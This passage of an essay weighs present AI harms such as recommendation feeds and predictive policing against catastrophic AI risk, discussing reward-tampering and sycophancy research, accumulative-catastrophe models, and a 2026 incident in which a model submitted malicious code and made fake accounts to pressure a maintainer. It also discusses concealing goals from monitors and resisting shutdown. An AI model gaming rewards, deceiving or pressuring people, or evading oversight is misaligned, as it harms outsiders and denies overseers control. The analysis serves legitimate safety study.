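2. Past some point, pursuing the proxy costs people something they value.
3. Owners who learn about the harm may keep the proxy because it benefits them.
4. Developers will train far more capable systems on proxies too.
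5. Those systems will find more damaging ways to pursue their proxies and will be harder to correct.

If all five are true, a failure like the one in feeds could recur on a catastrophic scale.

The Twitter experiment supports the claim that engagement differs from what people value, at least for political posts. It is less clear whether today's feeds have reached the point where more engagement makes people worse off. For example, Stray and colleagues' less polarising feeds increased the time people spent on X. Zuckerberg's reported reluctance to extend Facebook's 2020 ranking fix is evidence that owners may protect a harmful proxy.

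Developers also train more capable systems on proxies. Shah and colleagues describe chatbots that praise an argument when the user claims to like it and criticise the same argument when the user claims to dislike it. Their training used raters' approval as a proxy for accuracy, much as recommendation systems use clicks as a proxy for value, and raters tended to reward answers that matched their own views.

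They also cite an experiment on whether small faults can lead to worse ones. Researchers trained AI systems in settings that rewarded minor gaming such as flattery, and the systems occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their rewards. This is evidence of a connection between minor and serious gaming, but it falls far short of showing that such systems would cause a catastrophe.

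A sceptic can reply that a feed has no aims of its own and that its owner can switch it off. X's ranking software contains no plan to protect its weights, and nothing suggests that it acted to stop the company from publishing a lower weight for replies. Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommender did find sequences of posts that changed simulated users' tastes, which is a limited kind of planning. But it had no way to learn that anyone might turn it off, or to prevent it.

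Executives, shareholders and lawyers will fight to keep a profitable feed running, which defenders of the analogy could cite as resistance to shutdown. But courts can fine those people and legislators can overrule them. Neither option would work against an AI that had copied itself beyond their reach.

The sceptic's reply succeeds against the last premise but leaves the others mostly intact. Feeds are good evidence of how organisations behave when a flawed objective makes money, but they are almost no evidence of whether an AI would resist correction, which is what makes the programming system in the story so dangerous. If a company wanted engagement all along, its feed is an example of AI doing what its owner asked at other people's expense.

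### Could ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers think catastrophe could come without an AI takeover. The first part of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure, in which machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure. Christiano rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

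This is Goodhart's law applied to whole economies. Companies and governments hand more decisions to systems that pursue measurable goals, including the appearance of prosperity. Countries that slow this process fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, and the gradual loss of control looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong.

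*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it treats none of its objections as decisive. The scenario requires machine learning to widen the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals far beyond what human institutions already do, and people to fail to respond as the gap grows. Companies and regulators have sometimes responded to problems with feeds, as Meta did with its user surveys, but slowly and only partially.

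Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, caused abruptly by a single superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken economies, politics and trust until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

A scenario set in 2040 illustrates how this might happen. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people distrust official information, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars. The cyberattack is deliberate, so the catastrophe combines misuse with many unintended harms, including personalised manipulation through recommendation systems and discriminatory profiling.

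Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But economies and supply chains largely recovered, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims:

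- AI will cause several different kinds of harm.
- These harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the parts.
- The total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales assumes that no single actor initially dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has insatiable goals, so the argument does not start from a superintelligent AI. The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality causes unrest, repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, wealth shields powerful people from the damage, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what to do. Bales describes three possible routes to catastrophe, which are extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of decisions to AI, and a takeover that succeeds because society is already weak.

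The claim that the harms will amount to a catastrophe is the weakest, and a simple model shows why. Suppose every unit of harm causes r further units by making society less able to cope. If harm starts at h and r is below 1, the total is

h + hr + hr² + … = h / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total is twice the original harm, and if r is 0.9, it is ten times as large. Interaction can therefore greatly increase the total harm and still leave society able to recover. Harm grows without limit only if r stays at 1 or above despite how governments, companies and voters respond. No one has measured r for AI, and it would presumably change over time.

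Bales calls the three routes speculative and aims only to show that they deserve study. He also sets aside effects that would reduce the danger. For example, AI could strengthen cyber defence more than attack, or a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Leaving out these effects is reasonable when exploring how things could go badly wrong, but an estimate of how likely that is needs to include them.

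The experiments on feeds mostly found small effects or none, which gives little support to the idea that current recommenders are pushing societies towards collapse. But the experiments could not easily detect society-wide effects, which matter most to Kasirzadeh and Bales.

### Measured harms and untested fears

Researchers can measure the harms of predictive policing and recommendation systems already in use, though some may turn out to be small. By contrast, the evidence on catastrophic accidents consists of theory, laboratory tests and a few alarming incidents.

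One of those incidents happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so the incident does not show how the model would behave in normal use.

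The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. This makes simple confusion a less convincing explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also described the scenario as a test more often, so it is hard to tell how much safer they are.

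The model took a series of actions, including deception, against someone outside the test, which a PredPol map could not have done. The incident was still far from a catastrophe, and it is not evidence that the model had a long-term goal of its own.

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk could stop being low as the models improve.

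The absence of a catastrophe so far is only slightly reassuring. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of getting through 30 years without a catastrophe would still be about 4 percent (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Thirty years without one would be only just enough to reject that level of risk at the usual 5 percent significance level. Capable AI agents have existed for far less time, and each new generation differs from the last.

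Sceptics can fairly complain that this makes the worry difficult to disprove. A better test is to look for behaviour that would have to come first, such as models keeping an unwanted goal across many tasks, concealing it from monitors or resisting being shut down outside artificial tests. Repeated failure to find such behaviour in increasingly capable models would count against the worry, provided the models could not detect when researchers were looking.

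### Which harms should come first?

Kasirzadeh describes a split between researchers who study existential risk and those who study AI ethics. Geoffrey Hinton, a machine learning pioneer who had left Google to speak about AI's dangers, said in a 2023 interview that the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh suggests the two groups grew apart partly because they studied different kinds of AI. Some prominent writers on existential risk also hold views that many ethics researchers reject, such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

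The argument for prioritizing catastrophic AI accidents is based on how many people they could kill. A 0.1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, more than anyone attributes to predictive policing and recommendation systems. Preparation also has to come before such an accident, because nobody would be left to apply the lessons afterwards.

People who prioritize present harms can reply that nobody knows whether 0.1 percent is too high by a factor of ten or a thousand. The benefit of safety research is just as uncertain, whereas changing the label in the hospital software measurably changed which patients it would select. People an institution has already wronged also have a claim on it, whatever might happen to others later.

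Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative view can bring the two groups together, since reducing bias and manipulation would also reduce existential risk. I doubt this is the best reason to work on bias, because it depends on the weakest claim in the accumulation argument. Jailing someone because of a bad score is wrong even if civilisation is safe.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

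This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. But legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so talk of extinction could still divert political attention or funding from other harms, even if people worry about both. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare records of grants, hearings and laws from before and after such talk became common.

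Some work would help with both kinds of harm. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Auditors of police forecasts lacked records they needed, especially patrol logs. A law giving qualified outsiders access to records like these could cover both AI developers and police forces. Other work helps with only one kind of harm. Surveying a city to find out how much crime goes unreported will not reveal whether a programming system is hiding its goals, so people with limited budgets still have to choose between the two.
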